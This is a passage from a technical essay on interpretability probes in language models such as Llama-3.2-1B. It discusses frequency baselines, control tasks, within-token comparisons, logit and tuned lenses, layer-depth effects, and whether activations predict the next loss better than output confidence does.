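Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a later layer may have lost some of the information in the embedding while gaining information that the embedding lacks. They therefore fit one probe to the embedding alone and another to the embedding and the activation side by side, and take the difference between their scores. In the invented example, suppose that the embedding recovers 95% of the frequency part, for an R² of 0.57, and that the activation adds nothing further about frequency. Three probes that all score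 0.6 then look like this:

| Frequency part recovered | Context part recovered | R² | R² minus embedding R² | Gain from adding the activation to the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 33% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

Simple subtraction gives 0.03 each time, while the gain from adding the activation varies almost sevenfold. The two methods also gave different results in practice when Hewitt and colleagues probed RoBERTa, an earlier language model. With simple subtraction, information about parts of speech appeared to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already in the embedding decayed.

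A second baseline predicts the correct-token logit from counts alone. One regression uses the token's unigram log-probability, and another adds its bigram log-probability. Both should be scored on the same held-out positions as the probe. Such baselines can be very strong. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to predict the log-probabilities that over 1,400 language model checkpoints gave to words in ordinary sentences. For each word, they used only its unigram log-probability, its log-probability given the four preceding words, and the similarity of its meaning to that of its context.

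After the earliest steps of training, these three numbers always explained at least half of the variance. The share they explained peaked early in training, at between 86% and 98% depending on the model. The results on held-out words were almost the same, and it made little difference whether the counts came from the model's own training corpus. The models included every size of Pythia up to 12 billion parameters.

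Michaelov and colleagues did not test Llama-3.2-1B, and their sentences were more restricted than most text. For example, they left out sentences with capitalised words after the first word, and used only words that are a single token. But if three numbers can explain half the variance in a model's log-probabilities without access to its activations, a probe with an R² of 0.6 may predict barely better than those numbers do, or even worse.

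A high probe score can also look less impressive beside a token-only baseline in simpler tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the start of a sentence whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. The probe reached about 93% accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer got 67%, and a rule based only on the last token before the verb got 85%.

The last baseline of this kind tests whether the layers have compared the token with the prediction. It gives a linear probe the previous position's final vector concatenated with the current token's embedding. The probe can only add the contributions of the two vectors, so if a single activation vector from a later layer predicts the correct-token logit better, the layers have probably computed some of the comparison. The concatenated input requires twice as many weights, so the baseline is fair only if there is enough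 data to fit them.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Random labels test whether a probe is memorising tokens. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels. Each word kept its label in every sentence, so "fish" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on this control task.

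A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and predicted the random labels with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was about as accurate on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random labels. Even the linear probe had memorised many of the random labels. Heavier penalties on the weights and smaller training sets could improve selectivity with little loss of accuracy, though the right settings varied between tasks. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, did not help consistently.

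Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which may explain its small lead in accuracy.

For a correct-token-logit probe, the control gives each token type a number drawn at random from the real logits and uses that number as the label wherever the token occurs. A linear probe with 2,048 weights could do surprisingly well on this control. If the embeddings of 2,048 token types are linearly independent, some choice of weights fits any set of labels for them exactly, and the 2,048 most common types make up a large share of ordinary text.

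This control is informative only if the same token types appear in the fitting and test data. When Wang and colleagues used it with a split that put different token types in each set, the control R² was negative throughout training, as expected, because learning one type's random number doesn't help the probe predict another's. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's R², and higher than 1 for some targets. With such a split, the raw R² is easier to interpret, and it is better to run the control separately on a random split.

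*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unrealistic comparison. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same random label every time, so the best possible model for the task simply memorises each word's label. The objection applies even more strongly to logits, because a model gives the same token very different logits in different contexts. The probe is supposed to detect this variation, and the standard control removes all of it.

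### One token in different contexts

The most direct way to remove the effect of token frequency is to compare occurrences of the same token. "Fish" has the same frequency and embedding in "so long and thanks for all the fish" as in "she parked her fish outside the bank", but a competent model would give it a much higher probability in the first. A probe that only detects which token is present must give the same output for both.

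To measure this, we can take a token that occurs often in the test set, subtract its average target from each of its targets and its average prediction from each of its predictions, and calculate R² from what remains. Pooling the squared errors over many tokens gives one figure. The three probes in the table above would have within-token R² values of 0.15, 0.60 and 1.00, because the frequency part is constant for any one token, so only the context part is left.

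The within-token correlation is also worth reporting. Suppose four occurrences of "fish" have log-probabilities of −1, −3, −8 and −12, and the probe estimates −5, −5.5, −6.5 and −7. The order is right and the correlation is 0.99, but R² is only 0.33 because the probe gives the right signal too little weight, so its estimates vary much less than the targets.

Shuffling provides a matching control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control on a different task, predicting whether an activation taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the paper shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on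 the shuffled labels. Each of the 50 original probes outperformed its shuffled counterpart.

For the correct-token logit, one would shuffle the real values among occurrences of the same token. This keeps each token's average and spread, which addresses the objection about unrealistic labels. It also removes the link between the values and their context, so any R² a probe still achieves comes from the token.

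Results should also be broken down by token frequency, because a probe may work for common tokens and fail for rare ones. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern for facts that link two terms, such as a musician and the instrument they play. The more often the two terms appeared together in the training data, the better a linear map could replace the model's own computation, with a correlation of 0.82. Nobody knows whether the same holds for a model's estimate of its past predictions, but an average over all tokens would hide any such pattern.

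A probe could get a good within-token score without comparing the token to the model's prediction. Some contexts are more predictable than others, and the probe could estimate a higher logit for every token that follows a predictable context. The reverse test holds the context fixed and varies the token. G. and Lindsey used this design to study how a model reacts to surprise, appending single tokens from twenty different ranks of the model's own predictions, such as "were", "lived" and "built", to the same text. Because all the logits come from one position, any common shift cancels, and the differences between them exactly equal the differences in log-probability. But the higher-ranked tokens will often be the more common ones, so token frequency could again explain part of the probe's score.

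Testing the same two tokens in each of two contexts deals with both problems. In the earlier example, replacing "all" with "fish" lowered the true logit by 4 in one context and raised it by 4 in the other, a difference of 8 between the two changes. Any probe that just adds a number for the token to a number for the context gives a difference of 0. If a probe on a later layer recovers much of the true difference, on average over many such sets of four token-context pairs, neither token frequency nor the predictability of the context can explain it.

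## How the readout changes with layer depth

Drori's probes exceeded an R² of 0.6 in the second half of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers, except at the last one. This late rise makes more sense if the probe depends on the prediction made at the previous position than if it only recognises common tokens. That prediction also takes many layers to form, whereas recognising common tokens would not need so many layers, because the token's embedding enters the residual stream before the first one.

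### What reaches one position from the one before

At each layer, attention reads earlier positions as they were on entry to that layer. Layer 8 at position t can therefore use position t − 1 after only seven layers of processing, and the last layer can use it after only fifteen. The finished logits at t − 1 take all sixteen layers, so they never reach position t within the forward pass. This holds even when the model generates text one token at a time and finishes position t − 1 before starting position t, because layer 8 still reads only what entered layer 8 at t − 1. Only the identity of the chosen token passes from the finished output to the next position.

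This is deduced from the architecture rather than measured. It means the layers at position t must reconstruct the score from an unfinished prediction and the new token. They could also recompute how likely the token was, but eight layers at position t cannot in general repeat the computation of sixteen layers at t − 1.

A single attention head could do much of the comparison. With the vectors from the earlier example, the dot product of the head's query (the new token's embedding) and its key (the vector at "for") equals the true logit, which is 5 for "all" and 1 for "fish". But the head doesn't add this number to the residual stream, because it uses the dot products only to set the weights in its average of value vectors.

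Suppose the head divides its attention between the previous position and the first position in the text, which always scores 3. Real heads often put a lot of weight on the first position. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of a 12-layer model, the most important head in the last layer put 45% of its weight there. The weight on the previous position is then e^score / (e^score + e³). If that position contributes 1 along some direction and the first position contributes 0, the head adds exactly this weight to the stream:

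| Previous vector | New token | True logit | Amount the head adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | all | 5 | 0.88 |
| (2, 1) | fish | 1 | 0.12 |
| (−2, 1) | all | −3 | 0.002 |
| (−2, 1) | fish | 1 | 0.12 |

A linear fit from the last column to the true logits has an R² of 0.79, compared with 0.5 for the best linear probe on the two concatenated vectors. Most of the remaining error comes from low logits. Logits of 5 and 1 produce very different weights, but 1 and −3 both produce weights close to zero. A head like this would therefore distinguish good predictions from poor ones better than it would distinguish poor ones from very poor ones.

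A real head would also have less information to compare. After seven layers, the vector at "for" may have reached only (1, 1), which gives "all" a score of 3 instead of 5. Queries and keys in Llama-3.2-1B have 64 entries, compared with 2,048 in the residual stream, so one head can compare the token and the prediction along only a small share of the possible directions. Both the comparison and the probe should improve as the vector at t − 1 gets closer to its final state.

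### Reading a prediction before it is finished

How good the unfinished prediction is at each depth is a question that researchers have studied since 2020, when nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* introduced the logit lens. The method applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the vector after an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there:

lens logits at layer ℓ = unembedding × normalise(vector after layer ℓ)

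At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's output. At earlier layers of GPT-2, the top guesses tended to go from nonsense, to words of roughly the right kind, to good guesses. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top guess first completed the word as "autoreceptor" and only at later layers as "autoregressive".

Nothing guarantees that intermediate vectors will make sense to the unembedding. nostalgebraist suggested that they often do because each layer adds to a running vector instead of replacing it, and because a common penalty on large weights during training favours many small changes over a few big ones. A model could still store its unfinished predictions in a different arrangement. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens finds nothing interpretable before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The tuned lens, which that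 paper introduced, adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens logits at layer ℓ = unembedding × normalise(A × vector + b)

Training fits the matrix A and the constants b so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The resulting predictions have much lower loss than the logit lens's and appear at earlier layers.

For Llama-3.2-1B, a tuned lens would have about 4.2 million trainable parameters per layer and return 128,256 logits for the token after position t, whereas Drori's probe has 2,049 parameters and returns a single estimate for the token already at position t. The lens is trained to match the model's own output distribution, so its training never uses the correct token. To get a correct-token score from the lens, a researcher applies it at t − 1 and looks up the logit for the token at t, a look-up that a linear probe can't do itself.

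This suggests comparing the probe with a tuned lens applied at t − 1. After each layer, the lens gives a log-probability for the token at t, and the benchmark is how much of the variance in the final log-probability this estimate explains. If the layers at t compare the new token with the unfinished prediction from t − 1, a probe for log-probability should improve about one layer later than the benchmark does. The probe could also exceed the benchmark, because the layers at t can process the context themselves.

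Lenses can miss information in the residual stream, however. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and that information those layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a large gap between what the logit lens read and what was recoverable in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers. On prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the logit lens gave no correct answers in the first 16 layers, while a small neural network placed before the unembedding was right more than 90% of the time by layer 5. The network may have computed part of the answer itself, but its only input was the layer's vector, so that vector must already have contained the necessary information.

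The comparison also depends on the token at position t staying readable for long enough. In nostalgebraist's plots, the input token dropped far down the lens's ranking after the first layer, though it often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. The first "plasma" in a passage stayed unusually high, and nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. If so, a token's survival would itself indicate how badly the model had predicted it. But "G" and "PT", which were also new to their passage, faded quickly. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes to recover nearby tokens from two Llama models and found that this information tends to disappear in word-like sequences, such as the pieces of "northeastern". In such sequences, a token's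 identity may fade before a comparison late in the network.

### When predictions settle

In the 12-layer model that *Darkness Visible* examined, the tuned lens's top prediction was correct for 9% of tokens after the first layer, 16% after the sixth and 35% after the tenth. Most of the improvement came after the sixth layer. If Llama-3.2-1B follows a similar course, a reasonably good version of the previous prediction becomes available to position t only in the second half of the model.

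Early guesses depend heavily on token frequency. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four models as they continued Wikipedia text. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of those early guesses, and almost all of the early guesses outside the thousand most common tokens. Comparing the new token with the previous prediction at an early layer would therefore mostly measure whether the token is common, which is information the embedding already contains.

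How early a prediction seems to form depends on the lens. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after the first layer of two 32-billion-parameter models, the top guess of a linear readout with a constant matched the model's final choice about 20% of the time. The logit lens recovered almost none of the final choices until the last phase. Even with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, reaching 20% may require little context. If a third of final predictions are among ten tokens, as in Pythia-6.9B, guessing common tokens would account for much of that accuracy.

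A November 2026 study gives a more precise measure of when the model's score for the actual next word takes shape. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, used tuned lenses to calculate a word's surprisal after every layer, then defined its resolution depth as the average depth at which this surprisal changes, with larger changes counting for more:

D = sum of (depth of step × size of change) / sum of (size of change)

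Depth runs from 0 to 1, and the change in surprisal at each layer is assigned to that layer's midpoint. In a four-layer model, suppose a word's surprisal goes from 10 to 5, 4, 3 and 2. The changes are 5, 1, 1 and 1, at depths 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Multiplying each change by its depth and adding the results gives 2.5, and dividing by the total change of 8 gives D = 0.31. Another word might go from 10 to 9, 8, 3 and 2. It ends at the same surprisal, but most of the change comes in the third layer, so D is higher, at 4.5 / 8 = 0.56.

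Across ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, the median D was between 0.38 and 0.50, around the middle of the network. But 60% to 89% of words, depending on the model, reached 90% of their total change only in the top fifth of the network. Riccio and Maturo mainly used D to predict how long people take to read each word. Adding D improved predictions about a third as much as adding entropy did, and the gain disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers.

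It is less clear which words settle late. Gupta and colleagues found that function words and punctuation were the first to approach the top of the lens's ranking. Riccio and Maturo compared words with similar final surprisal and found that late-resolving words tended instead to be shorter, more common and somewhat more often function words. The two results are compatible because function words are usually easy to predict, and matching on surprisal removes that difference. Context also matters, since "the" was common among both early- and late-resolving words in one of Riccio and Maturo's corpora. The exact depths are uncertain too, because Riccio and Maturo used the released tuned lenses, which the 2025 revision of the tuned lens paper describes as severely undertrained.

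Resolution depth can also be used to check the account of Drori's result. Suppose two tokens end up with the same log-probability, but one resolves at a depth of 0.3 and the other at 0.6. A probe halfway through the model should do worse on the second, because less of its score had formed at t − 1 when position t could read it. The difference should shrink in later layers. If the probe did equally well on both tokens at every layer, it would more likely be relying on token frequency or on how predictable the context is.

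The R² above 0.6 just past the middle of Llama-3.2-1B is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because the unfinished prediction may not account for it alone. At a similar relative depth, the 12-layer model's top guesses were still wrong for most of the tokens it later got right. The two results are compatible, since a correct token's logit can be roughly accurate before that token becomes the top guess.

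### Why n-gram statistics peak earlier

If the score were due only to token frequency, it should peak early. The n-gram probes in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* did peak early, at the fourth and fifth of 16 layers in Pythia-1B and between the third and sixth of 24 in Pythia-410M. The first attention block can already read the embeddings of the two previous tokens, the only context these targets involve, so the probes don't need a partly formed prediction. Drori's probes did well only in later layers, which suggests that they picked up something beyond the frequency of the token and its immediate neighbours.

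The gap between Pythia's early peaks and Llama's late ones can't establish how the readout changes with depth, because depths may not carry over between model families. In *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), logit-lens probabilities changed more gradually from layer to layer in Pythia than in the other models tested. The best layer for an n-gram target may also be only slightly better than the ones after it, in which case frequency could still account for most of a high score at layer 12. The raw logit also includes a shift common to all tokens, which could have its own pattern across layers. Fitting all the targets in the same model, on the same text and with the same split would allow a fair comparison. One would then plot R² by layer for the unigram log-probability, the PMI terms and the model's own log-probability, along with the within-token R² for the last of these. A within-token curve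 that rises in the second half of the layers would be much better evidence than the gap between Pythia and Llama.

A related result for Llama-3.2-1B itself removes one of the complications. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used a ridge regression at layer 10 to estimate the average log-probability of all the tokens so far in a sentence, including the current one:

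target at position t = (sum of the log-probabilities of tokens 1 to t) / t

A probe fitted to sentences from newspapers and books, then tested on collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, reached an R² of 0.55 over all positions and 0.59 when fitted and tested only on the last token of each sentence. For five other models, the R² over all positions ranged from 0.56 to 0.73. Shifts common to all the logits can't contribute to these scores because the target is a log-probability, and memorising particular passages can't help because the test text is different. The result shows that the second half of this model contains information about its loss on tokens already read. But the average log-probability changes slowly from one token to the next and partly reflects how common the words are, so the probe could reach much of its score without detecting how good the latest prediction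 was.

### Why the last layer scores worse

The vector after layer 15 feeds into layer 16 at the same position and at later ones, so an estimate of the last prediction's success could still be useful there. The vector after layer 16 goes only to the unembedding, so information in it that isn't about the next token can only disturb the next prediction, unless it lies along directions that barely affect the logits. Training therefore favors removing the estimate in the last layer, or at least doesn't favor keeping it.

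Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence that late layers concentrate on the output. They asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as which month comes four months after March, and changed activations at different layers. Changing the vector at the starting month affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the vector at the final position, where the model gives its answer, affected it mainly in the last third. In a 16-layer model, this would put the transition at about layer 11. If making room for the next prediction were the whole explanation, one might expect the probe's score to decline from there, but Drori still found it above 0.6 at layer 15.

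A change of scale is another possible explanation. Multiplying every vector by the same number would not affect a fitted probe's estimates, because its weights would scale to compensate. But if vectors differ in length from one position to the next, the same direction can produce very different estimates. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) become identical after the final normalisation, yet a probe with weights of (1, 0) and no constant returns 3 for one and 6 for the other. Haim and McNamee found that in late layers the angle between two vectors tracked how different the model's predictions were, while their ordinary distance, which also depends on length, did not. Changing only a vector's length did not change the model's answers.

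The drop could also come from the software. The widely used Hugging Face Transformers library applies the final normalisation to the last layer's vector but returns the other layers' vectors without it, so a plot made from them would compare two different kinds of vector. If the earlier probes got part of their score from vector length, the last probe would lose that part. Drori's note does not specify which vector the last probe used.

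Billa found a related problem with the logit lens. On geography questions, its accuracy at the last layer of Qwen-1.5B was 0.002, while a tuned lens reached 0.576 at the same layer. A logit lens at the last layer should reproduce the model's own output, so the near-zero score suggests a normalisation problem rather than a loss of information, and Billa explains it the same way. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the tuned lens did not remove the drop. These results show that a last-layer drop can be an artefact, but they don't explain why a probe for the previous prediction would do worse, because both lenses estimate the next token.

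Finally, the residual stream might still contain the estimate in a form that a linear probe can't read. The result of refitting the probe on layers 15 and 16 depends on which of these explanations is correct.

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Expected result at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded vector includes the final normalisation | Record it before that step | R² returns to about the layer-15 level |
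| Vector length varies between positions | Divide every vector by its length | R² rises |
| The signal is no longer linear | Replace the probe with a small neural network | R² rises much more than at layer 15 |
| The signal is gone | Make all three changes | R² stays low |

Interpreting the neural network's result requires a comparison with layer 15, because the network might reconstruct the score from separate information about the token and the context. If it gained as much at layer 15, the improvement would be little evidence of what layer 16 had done.

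If the signal does turn out to be gone, the residual stream offers a direct way to find out how. The vector after layer 16, before normalisation, is the vector after layer 15 plus one update. With the layer-15 probe's weights w, the readout therefore splits exactly:

w · (vector after layer 16) = w · (vector after layer 15) + w · (update from layer 16)

Suppose the first term on the right is 5 for "all" and 1 for "fish". If layer 16 adds −4 and 0, both totals are 1, so the layer has erased the difference. Over many positions, erasure would appear as a strong negative correlation between the two terms. If the update is instead large and unrelated to the first term, layer 16 has obscured the estimate with other information, and a new probe might recover some of the estimate by using different directions.

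If the drop is real, it also weakens one uninteresting explanation for the high scores elsewhere, that neighbouring positions have similar logit shifts. A probe that relied mainly on this similarity should do well at the last layer, where it can read the current shift exactly. This argument applies only if the vector was normalised, which is another reason to record both versions.

### Choosing a layer without inflating its score

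Reporting the best of 16 layers on the test set makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose every layer has a true R² of 0.60 and each test measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 16 measurements would be about 0.635 on average. In practice, the layers share the same test text, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. But the inflation increases when the test set is small, or when researchers also try several penalties and targets. The best-layer n-gram scores for Pythia have this problem, because Wang, Mallinar and colleagues picked the layers by their test scores.

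The usual solution is to divide the documents into three sets, fit a probe for every layer on the first, choose the layer and the penalty λ on the second, and score the chosen probe once on the third. Wang, Qiu and colleagues went further by choosing the layer on a different task as well as different data. They picked layer 10 because it best separated intact sentences from scrambled ones, then used it to estimate log-probability. This keeps the choice of layer from inflating the score, although another layer might have been better for log-probability.

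When there are too few documents for separate training, validation and test sets, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. Riccio and Maturo divided their texts into ten parts and held out one at a time. They ran a second round of cross-validation within the other nine to choose the best single layer to compare with resolution depth, so the held-out part never influenced the choice. A comparison between a probe and a baseline should be equally fair. If the probe can choose among 16 layers, any baseline that uses activations should be able to as well.

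For questions about depth, it is better to plot the score at every layer than to choose one layer. The difference between layers 15 and 16 needs its own margin of error, which can be estimated by repeatedly resampling the test documents and recalculating both scores on each sample. This is more precise than comparing two separate margins because both scores come from the same text each time. The plot should also show how the layers are numbered, since studies differ in whether they count from 0 or 1 and whether they include the embedding.

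The best layer for a probe may be a poor place to change the model's behaviour. On Gemma-2-2B, Billa's trained linear classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet adding a vector to the residual stream in early layers did not change the probability of the answer the vector was meant to promote.

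## Whether activations predict the next loss better than output confidence does

A forward-looking probe has to estimate the model's loss before the next token is known. The output distribution already implies an expected loss, its entropy, so a probe adds information only if it predicts the loss better than entropy does. R² alone can't show whether it does, since even the best possible forecast made before the token is known may have a low R².

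### When a loss predictor can beat the model's own estimate

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out when such an improvement is possible. They consider a model that gives a probability p that some event will happen, such as a borrower defaulting. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the squared loss is (y − p)². A model whose probabilities are right can expect a loss of p(1 − p). For the logarithmic loss of a language model, the same reasoning gives the entropy. The advantage of a separate loss predictor is the amount by which it reduces the squared error of this self-estimate:

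advantage = average of (loss − self-estimate)² − average of (loss − predicted loss)²

Suppose a model assigns an event a probability of 0.8 in every case, and the event happens 80% of the time. The model is calibrated, even though the event is more common in one half of the cases than in the other.

| Group | How often the event happens | Model's estimate of its loss | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
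| A | 90% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.22 |

A loss predictor that can tell the groups apart predicts a loss of 0.10 for group A and 0.22 for group B, for an advantage of 0.06², or 0.0036. Using the same information to change the model's probability to 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B would lower the model's average loss from 0.16 to 0.15.

Calibration requires only that the probabilities be right on average over all cases with the same prediction. Multicalibration requires them to be right within many groups as well. More generally, it requires the model's errors to be uncorrelated with every function c in some chosen class, where each c takes values between −1 and 1:

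multicalibration error = the largest size, over all c in the class, of the average of (y − p) × c

If c is 1 in group A and −1 in group B, this average is 0.1, even though the errors themselves average zero.

The main theorem connects the two quantities in both directions. If a loss predictor has an advantage of α, the model has a multicalibration error of at least α/2 for this function:

c = (predicted loss − self-estimate) × (loss if the event happens − loss if it doesn't)

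In the example, c is −0.06 × (−0.6) = 0.036 in group A and −0.036 in group B. The error is then 0.1 × 0.036 = 0.0036, twice the guaranteed minimum. Conversely, anyone who finds an error of size β with a function of this form can build a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². Predicting a model's loss better than the model does is therefore about as hard as finding cases where its probabilities are systematically wrong.

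What counts as a failure depends on the information the loss predictor may use.

| Loss predictor | Information it may use | What an advantage reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | The model's output | Ordinary miscalibration |
| Input-aware | The output and the input | Wrong probabilities in groups defined by the input |
| Representation-aware | The output, the input and a representation of the input | Wrong probabilities in groups defined by that representation |

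A prediction-only loss predictor has no advantage in the example, because its input is 0.8 every time. A probe on the residual stream uses an internal representation, which the model computes on the way to its output. This representation contains no facts that are missing from the model's input, but it lets a simple probe use the model's computation without repeating it. An external representation, such as a doctor's notes about a patient whose X-ray the model has classified, can contain new facts.

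Gollakota and colleagues apply the theorem to networks with a second output trained to predict their own loss. Either the second output predicts the loss little better than the entropy of the main output does, or the main output could be improved. Similarly, if a linear function of a language model's middle layer predicts the loss better than the entropy does, the later layers did not make full use of an available signal that could have improved the prediction.

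Training should leave few signals in the activations that predict the next loss better than output confidence does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) conjectures that models trained only to predict text are well calibrated because a simple adjustment could lower a miscalibrated model's loss, and training should already have made such adjustments.

The advantage can be small even when the model's probabilities are substantially wrong. In the example, they are off by ten percentage points everywhere, but the loss has a total variance of 0.0576, so the advantage of 0.0036 corresponds to an R² of only 0.06. At p = 0.5, no loss predictor can have any advantage, however wrong the probability is, because the squared loss is 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

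Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection by training six kinds of model on two tables of bank customers and fitting loss predictors to each. The loss predictors' advantage grew with the model's multicalibration error and was negligible for models that were already well calibrated. The proofs cover yes-or-no events and bounded losses. Many of the results extend to more than two outcomes, but logarithmic loss has no upper bound and needs extra conditions, so the theorem suggests what to expect in next-token prediction but doesn't guarantee it.

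### What remains after controlling for confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested forward-looking probes on next-token loss in models with 70 million to 32 billion parameters. The method first removes the part of the loss that output confidence explains. Carmichael recorded the loss, the highest output probability and the activation's norm (length) at each position in a set of Wikipedia articles, then used least-squares regression to estimate the loss from the probability and the norm. The probe's label is 1 if the actual loss is above this estimate and 0 if it is below. For example, if the regression estimates a loss of 1.2 at two positions where the actual losses are 0.4 and 3.0, the labels are 0 and 1. A probe can separate these positions only by using information that the regression does not capture.

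Carmichael scored the probes by partial rank correlation. This replaces every probe score, loss and control by its rank, removes from the first two what a linear regression on the ranked controls explains, and correlates what is left. With one control, the formula is

partial correlation = (r_PL − r_PC × r_LC) / √((1 − r_PC²) × (1 − r_LC²))

where P is the probe's score, L is the loss and C is the control. Suppose two probes both have a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and output uncertainty has a correlation of 0.7 with it. If the first probe's correlation with output uncertainty is also 0.7, its partial correlation is only 0.02. If the second probe's is 0.4, its partial correlation is 0.34. The raw correlations are identical, but the first probe is almost entirely redundant.

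The controls made a large difference in all three models that Carmichael examined most closely.

| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Highest probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Highest probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Highest probability, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models, controlling for the highest probability and the norm removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). GPT-2, which has the most detailed results, is at the bottom of that range. Also controlling for entropy raises the share removed to 59% in GPT-2 and 84% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Entropy is the model's own estimate of its loss, so the last of the four rows is the closest to the comparison the theory requires.

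The remaining signal in GPT-2 isn't an accident of fitting, since probes trained on shuffled labels had an average partial correlation of 0.014. Simple statistics of the activation, such as its norm or the share of active entries, had partial correlations close to zero or negative. A curved relation between confidence and loss doesn't explain the signal either, because the partial correlation was still 0.319 when a small neural network that predicts loss from the highest probability and the norm replaced the linear control.

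A positive partial rank correlation does not prove that the model is miscalibrated, because entropy predicts the average loss and not its average rank. For example, one context might have two equally likely tokens, and another might have one token with probability 0.8 and three with probability 0.067 each. Their entropies are almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.72. But the loss is always 0.69 in the first context, while in the second it is 0.22 four times out of five and 2.71 otherwise. The second context usually has the lower loss, so a probe that distinguishes the two has some rank correlation with the loss after controlling for entropy, even if every probability is correct. Also controlling for the highest probability would remove this correlation for these two contexts, but distributions can have the same entropy and highest probability and still differ in shape.

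A stricter control uses the last layer's vector, which determines the entire output distribution. Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from this vector and added its estimate to the controls. At layer 8 of GPT-2, the partial correlation fell from 0.288 to 0.140. In Qwen 2.5 7B, making the network up to eight times wider did not change the result. This is the study's best evidence that a middle layer contains information about the loss that is hard to recover from the output. But the network also estimates the loss rather than its rank, so the previous objection still partly applies.

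The practical gain is small. Carmichael defined an error as a token with a loss above the median, then flagged the 10% of tokens that the probe ranked as riskiest and the 10% with the lowest output confidence. In GPT-2, the errors that only the probe flagged made up 10.8% of all errors. Replacing the probe's flags with random ones would have given 8.1%. With 20% flagged, the figures were 14.9% and 13.0%.

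Carmichael also applied probes fitted on Wikipedia to question answering. When 20% of questions were flagged, wrong answers flagged only by the probe made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all wrong answers in seven of nine model-task combinations. Carmichael did not calculate what random flags would catch on these tasks, but chance could account for most of these catches, judging by the 13.0% from the language-modelling test.

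### Models with almost no residual signal

In some models, little of the correlation remained after the basic controls. Llama-3.2-3B has a partial correlation of 0.091 and Llama-3.1-8B has 0.093, both below the floor of 0.15 that Carmichael set because random, shuffled and under-trained probes score near or below it. Llama-3.2-1B, the model in Drori's experiment, reaches 0.286 at its best layer, about 81% of the way through, or 0.120 after also controlling for the output-side network. Size doesn't explain the low scores, since Qwen 2.5 stays between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Mistral 7B scores 0.313, though it has the same number of layers, attention heads and activation entries as Llama-3.1-8B.

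The Pythia models make a fairer comparison because their developers trained them in nearly the same way. The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads scored between 0.100 and 0.106, while the six other configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and head count.

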